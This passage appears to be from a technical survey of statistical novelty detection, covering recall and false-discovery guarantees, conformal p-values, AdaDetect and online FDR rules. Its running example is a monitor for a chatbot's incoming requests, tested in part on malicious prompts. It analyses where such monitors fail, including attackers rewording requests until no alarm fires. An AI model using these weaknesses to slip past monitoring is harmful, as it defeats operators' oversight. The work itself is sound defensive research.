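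The method does not limit the false positive rate, but the operator can measure it before deployment by counting the trusted items above the threshold. A corollary to the theorem shows that with π at 1% and about 40 million items in each sample, the recall guarantee holds and the actual false positive rate is at most about 0.02 percentage points above the measured one.

### Recall and false alarms in experiments

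Liu and colleagues tested the method mainly with isolation forests. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random until each item is alone, and gives high scores to items it isolates in few splits. The researchers built the forest from trusted items and scored each one using only trees built without it. Otherwise the trusted items would have scored lower than new nominal ones, and the subtraction would have counted the difference as novelties.

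The first experiment used the same nine-feature synthetic data as the comparison of estimators of π. The target was 95% recall, and the method was given the true π. The table shows average recall over 100 runs, in per cent.

| π | 100 items per sample | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0 | 88.4 | 91.8 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 50% | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.0 |

These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. With π at 1% and 10,000 items per sample, the theorem's margin is 294 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing, but 95 of the 100 runs caught at least 85% of novelties. The theorem would require 9.3 million items per sample to guarantee that.

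At this setting, the median run flagged only 0.6% of nominal items, but the average was 5.4% because a minority of runs flagged very many. A threshold set with perfect knowledge would have flagged 1.4%. Thresholds were more often too high than too low. An operator would notice a threshold that is far too low from the alarms on trusted data, but would have no such sign of one that is too high.

The other tests used two sets of images and six tabular data sets from the standard UCI repository. In each, some classes were nominal and the rest novel, and the target was again 95% recall. The table gives results, in per cent, for six of the eight data sets.

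| Data set (items per sample) | Recall, π = 10% | False positives, π = 10% | Recall, π = 40% | False positives, π = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle (8,777) | 95.2 | 0.2 | 95.1 | 0.1 |
| Page blocks (1,112) | 90.5 | 18.8 | 94.7 | 16.0 |
| Landsat (1,600) | 90.2 | 34.8 | 94.2 | 44.7 |
| Covertype (10,000) | 91.9 | 79.0 | 94.8 | 85.0 |
| MNIST digits (10,000) | 93.6 | 34.0 | 95.0 | 32.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet (5,263) | 91.2 | 63.8 | 94.9 | 67.3 |

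Recall was near the target on the larger sets, especially when novelties were common. The false positive rate ranged from 0.06% to 85% on the UCI data and depended mostly on how well the detector separated the classes. On Covertype, the isolation forest separated them badly, so the method could reach its target only by flagging most of the nominal items. A monitor can therefore meet a recall guarantee and still be useless, since even a detector that scores items at random can catch 95% of novelties by flagging 95% of all items.

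### When the operator gets π wrong

So far we have assumed that the operator knows π. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper bound π′ is enough for the recall guarantee, as long as novel items exceed every threshold at least as often as nominal ones do. But no method can derive a useful upper bound from the two samples without further assumptions, so the operator has to get one from another source. A loose bound lowers the threshold and so causes more false alarms.

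In the UCI experiments, overstating π by up to one percentage point raised recall by at most 4.7 points but raised the false positive rate by as much as 24.6 points. On the Shuttle data, where the true π was 10%, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 3.6% with an assumed π of 10.4%, and to 17.4% with an assumed π of 10.8%.

The algebra explains why such small errors matter. With π′ in place of π, the subtraction yields

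(π/π′)F1 + (1 − π/π′)F0.

So a fraction 1 − π/π′ of the supposed novelties are nominal items, and the threshold has to catch these too. If π is 1% and the operator assumes 2%, half of the supposed novelties are nominal. To miss at most 5% of the supposed novelties, the detector can leave at most 10% of nominal items unflagged. Its false positive rate is therefore at least 90%, even if it ranks every novel item above every nominal one. At this target, a perfect detector can avoid false alarms only if π′ is at most about 1.05π.

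This restriction is severe for a monitor. Reviewers who read 3,000 random requests and find nothing novel can conclude that π is below about 0.1%. If the true value is 0.01%, a threshold based on the 0.1% bound would flag at least 94% of nominal traffic.

Understating π has the opposite effect. When false positives are rare, recall is about (1 − q) times the assumed π divided by the true π. An operator who aims for 95% recall but sets π at half its true value catches about 47% of novelties. Several estimators tend to underestimate π, so using them leads to missed novelties. Recall approached the target as the samples grew with most of the estimators that Liu and colleagues tried, but π was at least 10% in those tests.

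A method designed for genetic studies estimates π and still has a recall guarantee. In *Weak Signal Inclusion Under Dependence and Applications in Genome-wide Association Study*, Jeng, Hu and colleagues (2022) wanted to retain most of the genetic variants that affect a trait, although many have effects too weak to pick out individually. They use the same subtraction to estimate how many true signals a threshold misses. Their method requires no labelled signals and allows the signals to differ in distribution from one another, but it assumes that the noise distribution is known, which is like having an unlimited trusted sample.

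The theorem guarantees that the missed share stays within its target with probability approaching 1 as the number of variants grows, even if the variants are correlated. It requires every signal to exceed a minimum strength, which makes it possible to estimate the number of signals. When signals are weaker, the estimate is too low. In simulations with a target of 10% missed, the method missed 28% of signals at the lowest strength tested and 10% at the highest. An operator cannot check whether unknown novelties meet the minimum strength.

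### When nominal traffic shifts

The subtraction also assumes that nominal items in the logs have the same score distribution as trusted items. Suppose π is 1%, and the share of nominal traffic above the threshold is 1.1% in the logs but 1.0% in the trusted sample. The method counts the extra alarms as detected novelties and overestimates recall by about ten percentage points. At the chatbot's π of 0.01%, a share of 0.101% in the logs and 0.1% in the trusted sample would produce the same error.

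Wald and Saria (2023), in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, allow for such shifts without needing to know π. Like Blanchard and colleagues, they look for the classifier that flags the most unlabelled data within a limit on false positives. They assume that events rare in the trusted data remain fairly rare among nominal items in the new data. For instance, a hospital's mix of patients may change, but a kind of patient the hospital almost never saw before must not become common unless that kind counts as novel.

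The method was tested on medical records and on gene activity in mouse cells, where the share of novelties ranged from 0.5% to 6%. It ranked novelties better than an ordinary classifier trained to separate trusted from unlabelled data and a method that reweights the data, coming first in 18 of 23 trials. It had no advantage when the nominal data did not shift.

Their theorem limits the total error, which is (1 − π) times the false positive rate plus π times the missed-novelty rate. When π is small, this only weakly limits the missed-novelty rate. To guarantee 95% recall at π = 1%, the bound would have to be 0.05% or lower. Wald and Saria use "recall" differently, to mean the flagged fraction of all unlabelled data.

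Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, use "recall" in the same way and extend the approach to large networks. They assume that some classifier can separate novel from nominal items without error, and that every kind of nominal item in the new data could also have occurred in the trusted data. They also prove that a weaker condition, that each known class has some items that no novelty resembles, is not enough. If the nominal distribution can shift freely, any algorithm will do no better than chance in some cases that meet this condition, even though a perfect classifier exists.

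### New kinds of novelty and adversaries

A recall guarantee applies to the average over novelties in P1, so a detector with 95% recall could miss every request of a kind that makes up 4% of novelties. The guarantee also holds only if future novelties come from the same P1 as those in the logs, so it does not cover a kind that first appears after the logs were collected.

Liu and colleagues consider a fixed P1 reasonable for their example, a survey of freshwater insects in which some specimens belong to species the classifier has never seen. Insects do not adapt to the classifier, but people trying to evade a chatbot's monitor can reword a request until it raises no alarm, and the scores of earlier attacks are then of little use for predicting later ones. Liu and colleagues say that a PAC-style guarantee makes no sense against such an adversary, and that safety there would need a different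 kind of guarantee.

*Beyond Perturbations* (2020) offers a guarantee for classifiers that may decline to answer. It limits both errors on the test items that the classifier accepts and the share of ordinary items that it rejects, even when an adversary who knows the learning algorithm and the training distribution chooses the test distribution. The learner receives labelled training items and unlabelled test items. The algorithm, Rejectron, searches for alternative classifiers that agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on the test data. The final classifier abstains where they disagree.

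This guarantee does not limit missed novelties. A novel item may pass unflagged as long as the classifier labels it correctly, which could suit a system that sorts requests by topic but not a monitor meant to detect new kinds of request. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the approach and also covers an adversary who picks the test items one by one instead of drawing them from a distribution. Learning is then possible only if the correct labels in training are related to those in the test, but a request of an entirely new kind may have no correct label among the known ones.

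## Choosing a threshold that limits false discoveries in a batch

A threshold that guarantees recall may flag most of the nominal traffic. Reviewers with little time may prefer a guarantee that limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false. For a fixed batch of items, such as last week's logs, an operator can get this guarantee without knowing the novel share π and with a trusted sample of any size. But it does not limit the number of missed novelties, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has an FDR of zero.

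### Conformal p-values

The operator trains a detector on part of the trusted sample and holds out the other ℓ items as a calibration sample. The conformal p-value of an item in the batch is

p = (1 + number of calibration items that score at least as high) / (ℓ + 1).

A request has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005, if four of 999 calibration items score at least as high as it does. A request that scores higher than all 999 gets the smallest possible p-value, 0.001.

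These p-values are valid if a nominal request is exchangeable with the calibration items. The request is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It is in the top five with probability 5/1,000, so its p-value is 0.005 or less with probability 0.5%. In general, a nominal item has a p-value of t or less with probability at most t, for any distribution of requests and any detector. A poor detector fails to give novel items small p-values, but it does not make small p-values more common among nominal items.

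### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

A fixed cutoff on p-values limits only the false positive rate. In a batch of 1,000 mostly nominal requests, a cutoff of 0.01 flags about ten nominal ones. These are a small share of the alarms if there are also 200 correct ones, but about two thirds if there are only five.

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) rule, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, adapts the cutoff to the batch. Let m be the number of items in the batch and α the target FDR.

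1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k items with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no k qualifies.

In a batch of m items, at most about mt nominal items should have p-values at or below a cutoff of t. If k items in the batch have p-values that low, mt/k is a cautious estimate of the share of those k that are false alarms. The rule flags as many items as possible while keeping this estimate at or below α.

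Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the rule works for independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share one calibration sample. If that sample contains few high-scoring items, the p-values of all nominal items in the batch are too small. Stephen Bates and colleagues proved in 2023 that the rule still controls the FDR, because the p-values have positive regression dependence: when one nominal p-value is larger, the others also tend to be larger. Earlier work had shown that the BH rule controls the FDR under this dependence. The FDR is at most α times the nominal share of the batch.

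### How large the calibration sample must be

With a batch of 1,000 requests, 999 calibration items and a target of 10%, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The rule flags k requests only if all their p-values are at most 0.1 × k/1,000. That limit reaches 0.001 at k = 10, so the rule flags either nothing or at least ten requests. Ten requests that outscore every calibration item are enough, as are 20 that each have at most one calibration item scoring above them.

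In general, if c calibration items score above the threshold, the number of alarms must be at least

m(c + 1) / (α(ℓ + 1)).

The table gives this minimum for a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10%.

| Calibration items above the threshold | Alarms needed, ℓ = 999 | ℓ = 4,999 | ℓ = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The operator needs about m/α calibration items, or 10,000 here, to be able to flag a single novelty. If they can expect at least M alarms, m/(αM) items are enough. Marandon, Lei and colleagues recommend a calibration sample as large as the batch when there are enough trusted items, in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (2022).

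A small calibration sample also makes the rule stricter than its target requires. If all 1,000 requests are nominal, any alarm is false, so the FDR is the chance of raising one. With 999 calibration items, an alarm usually requires ten requests to rank above every calibration item. This happens by chance in about one in 1,000 batches, so the FDR is about 0.1%, far below the 10% target. Marandon and colleagues prove that the FDR equals α times the nominal share when α(ℓ + 1)/m is a whole number, as it is with 9,999 calibration items.

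The chatbot is a much harder case, with 100 novel requests among a million each day. Suppose a detector finds 80 of the novel requests. For 90% of its alarms to be correct, it can flag only about nine nominal requests, or one in 112,000. With 89 alarms, the formula requires at least 112,000 calibration items, even if none of them scores above the threshold. A sample of that size would contain about one item that does, which would double the requirement. With a million calibration items, the added 1 in the formula would have little effect.

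The detector in the original example raises 1,000 false alarms and 80 correct ones. The BH rule would raise the threshold until the estimated share of false alarms was low enough, and would flag nothing if no threshold achieved this. So an empty list may mean only that the detector is too weak.

### AdaDetect

Bates and colleagues used one-class scores, which depend on trusted data alone. Such a score gives large p-values to novelties that lie among the most ordinary items, and the BH rule will then never flag them. Marandon and colleagues' method, AdaDetect, learns the score from the batch as well:

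1. Split the trusted sample at random into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Train a classifier to separate the training part from a mixture of the calibration part and the batch.
3. Score the calibration items and the batch with this classifier, and compute the conformal p-values.
4. Apply the BH rule.

Scoring the same unlabelled items that the classifier trained on would normally spoil the calibration, because memorisation raises their scores. AdaDetect avoids this by putting the calibration items in the mixed class too, so that their scores rise in the same way.

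The proof relies on this symmetry. If the operator swapped a calibration item with a nominal request from the batch, both would still be in the mixed class, so training would produce the same classifier and the two items would exchange scores. If the items are exchangeable, their scores are too, and a nominal request is still equally likely to have any rank. Marandon and colleagues also prove that the p-values keep the positive dependence that the BH rule requires.

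The guarantee holds for any classifier, as long as training does not use information about which items in the mixed class are calibration items. An operator who stopped training when the batch scored highest relative to the calibration sample would violate this condition. They can instead tune the classifier on items held out from the training part. An older approach estimates the densities of nominal and novel items and flags those that are probably novel. Its FDR can exceed the target if the estimates are poor, whereas a poor classifier only causes AdaDetect to miss more novel items.

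AdaDetect adapts to the novelties in the batch because an ideal classifier trained to distinguish trusted from unlabelled data ranks items by their likelihood ratio. Marandon and colleagues recommend the cross-entropy loss, which neural networks commonly use, because minimising it produces this ranking. Minimising the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, produces only a yes-or-no answer in the ideal case.

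Mixing in the calibration items dilutes the novelties. If 50 of the 1,000 requests are novel, they make up 5% of the batch but only 2.5% of a mixed class that also contains 999 calibration items. A larger calibration sample therefore allows smaller p-values but makes the classifier's task harder. If every novelty is one of a kind, the classifier has no pattern to learn from the batch, and a one-class score may do better.

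### E-values and full-conformal detection

Splitting the trusted sample leaves fewer items for training and for calibration. It also makes the alarms depend on a random split, and an operator could try several splits and keep the most convenient result. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) describes a method that uses every trusted item for both training and calibration, and replaces p-values with e-values.

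An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the item is nominal. Large values are evidence of novelty, because a nominal item has at most a 1 in 20 chance of an e-value of 20 or more. The e-BH rule, the counterpart of BH for e-values, finds the largest k for which at least k items have e-values of m/(αk) or more, and flags those items.

The e-BH rule controls the FDR however the e-values depend on one another. If the rule flags k items, each flagged nominal item contributes 1/k to the share of false alarms. Its e-value is at least m/(αk), so 1/k is at most α/m times its e-value. The share of false alarms is therefore at most α/m times the sum of the nominal items' e-values. That sum has an expected value of at most m, whether or not the e-values are independent, so the FDR is at most α.

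In the full-conformal method, an item that scores below a threshold T has an e-value of 0. An item at or above T has the value

e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of trusted items at or above T),

where n is the size of the trusted sample. T is the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false alarms is at most α. If ten of 1,000 requests outscore all 999 trusted items, each of the ten has an e-value of 1,000. This is exactly what e-BH requires for ten alarms at a target of 10%.

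The simplest version trains one outlier detector on the trusted sample and the batch together, without labels showing which source each item came from. It flags the same items as the BH rule applied to the same scores. A more flexible version trains a separate scoring function for each item in the batch. The training must treat that item and the trusted items alike, but it can use the rest of the batch as unlabelled data. This version can also choose among several detectors for each item.

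The BH rule can exceed its false discovery target after such a choice. Lee and colleagues construct a case with three trusted items, two batch items, no novelties and a target of 50%. Each p-value is valid on its own, but the rule raises a false alarm 60% of the time. The e-values remain valid, and e-BH still keeps the false discovery rate within the target.

E-BH can waste evidence because it treats an e-value just below the cutoff as zero and one far above it as equal to the cutoff. Lee and colleagues' method recovers some of this evidence. If an item is nominal, swapping it with any trusted item gives an equally likely data set. The method recomputes the e-values for these swaps and raises an item's e-value to the cutoff if doing so does not increase its average over the swaps. This can add alarms but never removes any.

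In simulations with only 150 trusted items, the full-conformal method found more novelties than either split method at every signal strength, and AdaDetect found the fewest. The items had 50 features, and the batches contained 50 or 200 items, of which 20% or 40% were novel. In the smallest case, if half the trusted items were used for calibration, AdaDetect's classifier would have to learn from a mixed class of 125 items with only ten novelties. With 1,000 trusted items and 1,000 in the batch, the split methods did much better, but the full-conformal method still did best.

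The simulated novelties were scattered more widely than nominal items around the same centres, so they tended to lie in sparse regions, where one-class and outlier detectors do well. The comparison gives little evidence about novelties in dense regions, where AdaDetect should have its largest advantage.

### The experiment on malicious prompts

Lee and colleagues also tested their method on a public collection of language-model prompts, each labelled benign or malicious. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 2,000 benign prompts as the trusted sample and a batch of 80 benign and 20 malicious prompts. They withheld the batch's labels from the method.

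Three embedding models each turned every prompt into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 40 numbers. They paired each embedding model with isolation forests of 50, 100, 200 and 400 trees, which gave 12 candidate detectors. For each prompt in the batch, the method estimated how many alarms each candidate would produce and combined the scores of the best three. To keep the choice fair, it pooled the prompt with the trusted sample and treated the highest-scoring item in the pool as the one under test, even if that item came from the trusted sample.

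The measured FDR stayed below the target at all four levels tested: 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The method found nearly as many malicious prompts as the best single candidate, which the researchers could identify only afterwards from the labels. It also found a similar number to the BH rule applied to the same combined scores, a procedure with no FDR guarantee. It generally found more than the best candidate did under Bates and colleagues' split method.

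The automatic choice of detector therefore worked well, but the conditions were easier than those a monitor would face. Malicious prompts made up 20% of each batch, 2,000 times the chatbot's share of novel prompts. With 2,000 trusted prompts and a batch of 100, a single prompt could trigger an alarm at the 10% target by outscoring every trusted prompt. All 12 candidates were isolation forests, and the experiment did not include AdaDetect, so it does not show whether a classifier trained on the unlabelled prompts would have found more malicious ones.

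Computation may also limit the method. Training a separate detector for each item would require a million training runs for a day of the chatbot's traffic. In the experiment, the researchers avoided this by training each isolation forest once on the pooled data, but they still had to choose detectors separately for each prompt.

### Items that are unusual only in context

A 3,000-word request may be normal for someone who wants a document summarised but unusual for someone who wants a recipe. A standard p-value can miss this difference because it compares the request's score with the scores of all calibration items. A localised p-value gives more weight to calibration items with a similar context, but the comparison then relies on fewer items.

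Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, use the unlabelled batch to make up for this loss. For each item, they use both the calibration sample and the batch to estimate how scores are distributed in similar contexts. Because the batch may contain novelties, they use a classifier to estimate how it differs from the calibration sample, and weight its items accordingly. They then find where the item's score falls in its local distribution and rank that position against those of the calibration items to get a p-value. The p-value is valid because the estimate treats the item and the calibration sample symmetrically.

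These p-values lack the positive dependence that the BH rule requires. To restore the FDR guarantee, Wu and colleagues compute a separate cutoff for each item and sometimes drop alarms at random. Their method also automatically sets how similar two contexts must be to count as close.

The tests used house prices, with neighbourhood type as the context, and bicycle rentals, with hour of the day as the context. The residual score measures how far a value is from its prediction, and the quantile score measures how far it falls outside a predicted range. The table gives the percentage of novelties found, with the measured FDR in brackets. The target FDR was 20%.

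| Data and score | Localised, with batch | Localised, calibration only | Ordinary p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, residual | 79.2 (15.2) | 61.5 (16.8) | 56.5 (15.0) |
| Houses, quantile | 64.2 (14.0) | 52.0 (15.3) | 52.9 (13.3) |
| Bicycles, residual | 57.3 (15.8) | 39.3 (23.8) | 25.8 (14.5) |
| Bicycles, quantile | 50.2 (16.5) | 38.8 (20.9) | 38.3 (14.9) |

Adding the batch increased detections in every case. Localisation with calibration data alone exceeded the FDR target on the bicycle data, which Wu and colleagues attribute to dependence over time. But the tests favour methods that use context, because the "novel" houses were those with the most extreme scores within each type of neighbourhood, and the researchers created the novel rental counts by adding a large amount to real ones. For a chatbot, the operator would also have to decide what counts as context, and the distance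 the method uses to compare contexts works poorly when they have many features.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the data

The FDR is an average over many batches and calibration samples, and the share of false alarms in any one batch can be much higher. In the example with 999 calibration items, about one nominal request outscores all of them on average, but in a quarter of batches two or more do, and in about 3% five or more do. If the batch contains no novelties, a target of 10% allows a list made up entirely of false alarms one time in ten.

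The guarantee also requires the operator to fix the target in advance. It no longer holds if a 5% target yields only a few alarms and the operator raises it to 10% to see more. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, demonstrate the problem on a related task, choosing promising pairs of drugs and disease targets. They started with a 5% target and raised it in steps of five percentage points until the BH rule selected at least 5% of the pairs. The final target understated the actual share of false selections.

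Song and colleagues instead calculate, for every possible threshold, an upper bound on the share of alarms in the current batch that are false. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, none of these bounds is too low. The operator can therefore pick a threshold after seeing all the alarms and comparing the bounds.

Exchangeability determines the joint distribution of the nominal p-values. Their ranks behave like those of random numbers, so a computer can simulate them without any information about the requests. The method simulates many batches and sets a limit for each cutoff so that the number of nominal items below the cutoff rarely exceeds the limit at any cutoff. Dividing each limit by the actual number of alarms at that cutoff gives the bounds.

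Two refinements make the bounds tighter. The first uses the number of large p-values to put an upper limit on the number of nominal items in the batch. The second uses the fact that adding five alarms to a list can add at most five false ones. The bounds also apply to scores that AdaDetect learns from the batch.

In a simulation with 1,000 calibration items and a batch of 1,000, of which 10% were novel, the bounds held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, above the target of 90. But bounds that cover every threshold can be loose at any particular one, as Song and colleagues note for the threshold that the BH rule picks. The bounds suit an operator who wants to explore the alarms before deciding how many to review. An operator who will always use the same target may prefer the BH rule and accept that it limits the share of false discoveries only on average.

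### When the batch does not match the trusted sample

All these guarantees fail if nominal items in the batch are not exchangeable with the trusted ones. Suppose a batch of 1,000 requests contains ten about homework, a harmless topic missing from the trusted sample, and nothing that the operator would want to catch. If AdaDetect's classifier learns to recognise homework, those ten requests score higher than all 999 calibration items, and the BH rule flags them. Every alarm is false, although the target false discovery rate was 10%. A one-class score might not have flagged these requests.

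Repeated requests can cause the same problem. If a customer's script sends one harmless request dozens of times on the day of the batch, the copies form a cluster with no counterpart in the calibration sample. Keeping only one copy of each request in both the trusted sample and the batch removes the simplest cases.

Lee and colleagues consider a trusted sample of benign prompts gathered from a selected group of people, whose prompts may differ from those of ordinary users. They prove that weighted e-values restore the guarantee if the operator knows how much more or less likely each prompt is in nominal traffic than in the trusted sample. Knowing this ratio is realistic when the operator chose the group by known characteristics, but much harder when traffic has changed for unknown reasons.

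The guarantee also covers only the batch analysed. AdaDetect's classifier has trained on the calibration items but not on a request that arrives the next day, so the new request's score is not comparable with theirs. The operator has to retrain the classifier with the new request in the mixed class, and needs further rules to control false discoveries across successive batches.

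## Deciding item by item on a stream that never ends

AdaDetect and the other batch methods decide which items to flag once all the items have arrived. The operator of a live chatbot has to decide about each request within moments, and the requests never stop. Each request is another statistical test, so monitoring a stream becomes what Hennhöfer and colleagues call a multiple-testing problem. A fixed threshold does not solve it, since the chatbot's 1,000 false alarms a day add up to 365,000 a year, even if no novelties occur.

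### Control in each batch is not control overall

Cutting the stream into short batches and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) rule to each can keep the false discovery rate (FDR) within its target in every batch, yet still produce mostly false alarms across the stream. Suppose an operator does this for 1,000 batches with a 10% FDR target, and only ten of the batches contain a novelty, one each. In a batch without novelties, the FDR is the probability of any alarm, so the target allows about 99 of the 990 batches without novelties to raise one. If the detector also finds all ten novelties, there are about 99 false alarms and 10 true ones, so about 91% of the alarms are false.

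The two figures differ because a silent batch counts as having no false discoveries. About 890 silent batches lower the average, but the reviewers see only the alarms.

Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023) showed the effect in a simulation in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*. They split series of 1,000 points into ten windows of 100 and applied the BH rule to each window with a target FDR of 10%. The FDR within the windows met that target, but over the whole series it averaged more than 20%.

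A related measure, the modified FDR (mFDR), is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms. Unlike the FDR, if the mFDR is at most 10% in every batch, it is also at most 10% for all the batches combined. In the example, a batch picked at random yields on average 0.099 false alarms and 0.01 true ones, so its mFDR is 91%, which equals the share of all alarms that are false.

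### Spending and earning an error budget

In 2008, Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed alpha-investing, a way to control errors without batches. The monitor starts with a small error budget, called "wealth". Each test uses some of it, and a higher threshold uses more. Each alarm restores some. When the wealth is gone, testing has to stop.

Later rules make the accounting more explicit. Let α_t be the threshold for the p-value of item t, so that the monitor flags the item if its p-value is at most α_t. A nominal item passes this threshold with probability at most α_t. The sum of all the thresholds so far is therefore an upper limit on the expected number of false alarms, and dividing it by D, the number of alarms so far, gives a cautious estimate of the false share. The monitor chooses its thresholds so that

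(α_1 + α_2 + … + α_t) / max(D, 1) ≤ α.

With a 10% target, the thresholds can total at most 0.1 until the second alarm, 0.2 until the third, and so on. Every item uses up some of this allowance, whether or not the monitor flags it.

LOND and LORD, two rules by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, spread the budget over an endless stream. In both, the operator fixes a sequence of weights γ_1, γ_2, … in advance that add up to 1. LOND sets the threshold for item t at

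α_t = αγ_t(D + 1),

so each alarm raises all later thresholds. LORD restarts the sequence of weights at every alarm. In an improved version, LORD++, the threshold is

α_t = s_0γ_t + (α − s_0)γ_{t−τ1} + α(γ_{t−τ2} + γ_{t−τ3} + …),

where s_0 is the initial wealth and τ1, τ2, … are the times of the alarms so far. The threshold jumps just after an alarm and then declines until the next one. This suits novelties that arrive in bursts, since the first alarm makes the next ones easier to raise.

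Javanmard and Montanari (2016) proved in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* that a broad class of such rules controls the FDR at every point in the stream if the p-values of nominal items are independent of all the others. Earlier proofs had covered only the mFDR.

SAFFRON, which Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues published in 2018, uses the budget more selectively. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, it deducts nothing for items with p-values below the cutoff and twice as much as LORD for the rest. Half of all nominal p-values lie above 0.5, so the average deduction for nominal items is the same as LORD's, while novel items mostly use none of the budget. SAFFRON therefore saves roughly the share of the budget that LORD would have used on novel items, which is considerable if half the items are novel and negligible if one in 10,000 is.

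### When the budget runs out

All these rules depend on regular discoveries. Without an alarm the thresholds keep falling, which makes the next alarm less likely, and after a long quiet spell the monitor can no longer raise one. Researchers call this "alpha-death". Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, consider it the biggest practical problem with using online FDR rules to detect anomalies. They expect anomalies to make up less than 1% of a typical stream.

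The operator can slow the decline by choosing weights that fall more gradually. But the weights must still add up to 1, so this lowers the early thresholds.

Rebjock and colleagues' remedy is to let the monitor forget. They build on a "decaying memory" version of the FDR from earlier work by Ramdas and others, in which an alarm raised k items ago counts only d^k, where d is slightly less than 1. With d = 0.99, an alarm 100 items back counts 0.37 and one 1,000 items back almost nothing. Old spending fades along with old alarms, so the budget recovers by itself. The threshold then never falls below

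αη(1 − d),

where η is a constant that smooths the ratio of false alarms to all alarms.

The researchers simulated streams of 20,000 values with anomaly rates from 0.01% to 90% and a 10% target. As anomalies became rarer, the recall of LORD and SAFFRON quickly fell to zero, and their precision looked excellent only because they raised no alarms. The versions with decaying memory, at d = 0.99, still found anomalies and kept the decaying-memory FDR under control, but a growing share of all their alarms was false.

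This happens because decaying memory has the same weakness as control in batches. With α = 0.1, d = 0.99 and η = 1, the lowest threshold is 0.001, the false positive rate at which 93% of the chatbot's alarms were false. The decaying-memory FDR can still be low, because it covers only about the last 100 requests, and most stretches of that length contain no alarms and count as zero. For the minimum threshold alone to produce no more than one false alarm per nine novelties, the memory would have to span about 9,000 requests, roughly the number that contain one novelty. The operator therefore needs some idea of the novel share π to choose d, and Rebjock and colleagues leave that choice open.

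They also tested the rules on the Server Machine Dataset, a collection of measurements from computer servers in which 4.16% of time points are anomalous. Neither the ordinary nor the decaying versions of LORD and SAFFRON kept the ordinary FDR close to its target. Both versions kept the decaying-memory FDR much closer to its target, and the decaying versions found more anomalies at low targets. The test was difficult for all the rules because the researchers used the smallest of several p-values at each time point, and that minimum is too small to be a valid p-value. However, the frequent anomalies made the test easier by keeping the budget full.

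In the simulations, a simple fixed threshold gave a similar precision-recall curve. The claimed advantage of the decaying rules is that the operator can specify the desired error rate beforehand, without labels.

### P-values that cannot get small enough

The simulations computed p-values from the true nominal distribution, so these could be as small as needed. A conformal p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration items, and online rules soon require p-values smaller than that.

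Take LOND with a 10% target and the weights γ_t = 6/(π²t²), where π is the circle constant and not the novel share. These weights are about 0.61/t², so 61% of the budget goes to the very first request. If the monitor has flagged nothing by the 1,000th request, the threshold is

0.1 × 0.61 / 1,000² ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸.

A p-value that small requires more than 16 million calibration items. The chatbot receives about 12 requests a second, so it reaches this point within a minute and a half. Its first novelty will typically arrive around the 10,000th request, when the required number of calibration items is 1.6 billion.

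With a more realistic 10,000 calibration items, the monitor can raise its first alarm only among the first 24 requests. If it raises none, the threshold from the 25th request onwards is below the smallest possible p-value. Since only alarms replenish the budget, the monitor can then never raise one, however strange the requests become.

Flatter weights help somewhat. If the operator divides the budget equally among the first 100,000 requests, each has a threshold of one in a million before the first alarm, and a p-value needs a million calibration items to get that low. But the budget runs out in less than two and a half hours unless the monitor flags something first.

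Adding new trusted items to the calibration sample as the stream goes on does not remove the conflict either. Even if every request joined the sample after the monitor had dealt with it, the smallest possible p-value would shrink only in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over an endless stream is infinite, but the weights must have a finite sum. Any steadily declining weights therefore eventually fall below the smallest possible p-value unless the monitor raises alarms regularly.

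A shared calibration sample also makes the p-values dependent, which the proofs for LORD and SAFFRON do not allow. LOND remains valid under the kind of positive dependence that a shared sample produces. But a guarantee that averages over calibration samples is less reassuring when the operator uses one sample for months. If the monitor flags any request that outscores all 9,999 calibration items, the false positive rate is one in 10,000 on average over all possible samples. In about one sample in 20, however, the highest score is so low that the true rate is more than three in 10,000, and it stays that high until the operator replaces the sample.

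### Sliding windows with a corrected level

Krönert and colleagues avoid the shrinking budget by treating every item the same way. When an item arrives, their method applies the BH rule to the m most recent p-values, including the new one, and flags the item if its p-value is below the resulting cutoff. They prove that if the stream is a stable mixture of independent items, its long-run share of false alarms equals the mFDR of a single window. Controlling that share therefore requires controlling the window's mFDR, which the BH rule at level α does not do.

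Their solution is to run the BH rule at a stricter level. If the operator knows the novel share π, the level is

α′ = α / (1 + (1 − α)/(mπ)).

The correction is large when mπ, the expected number of novelties per window, is small, because most windows then contain no novelties and any alarm in them is false.

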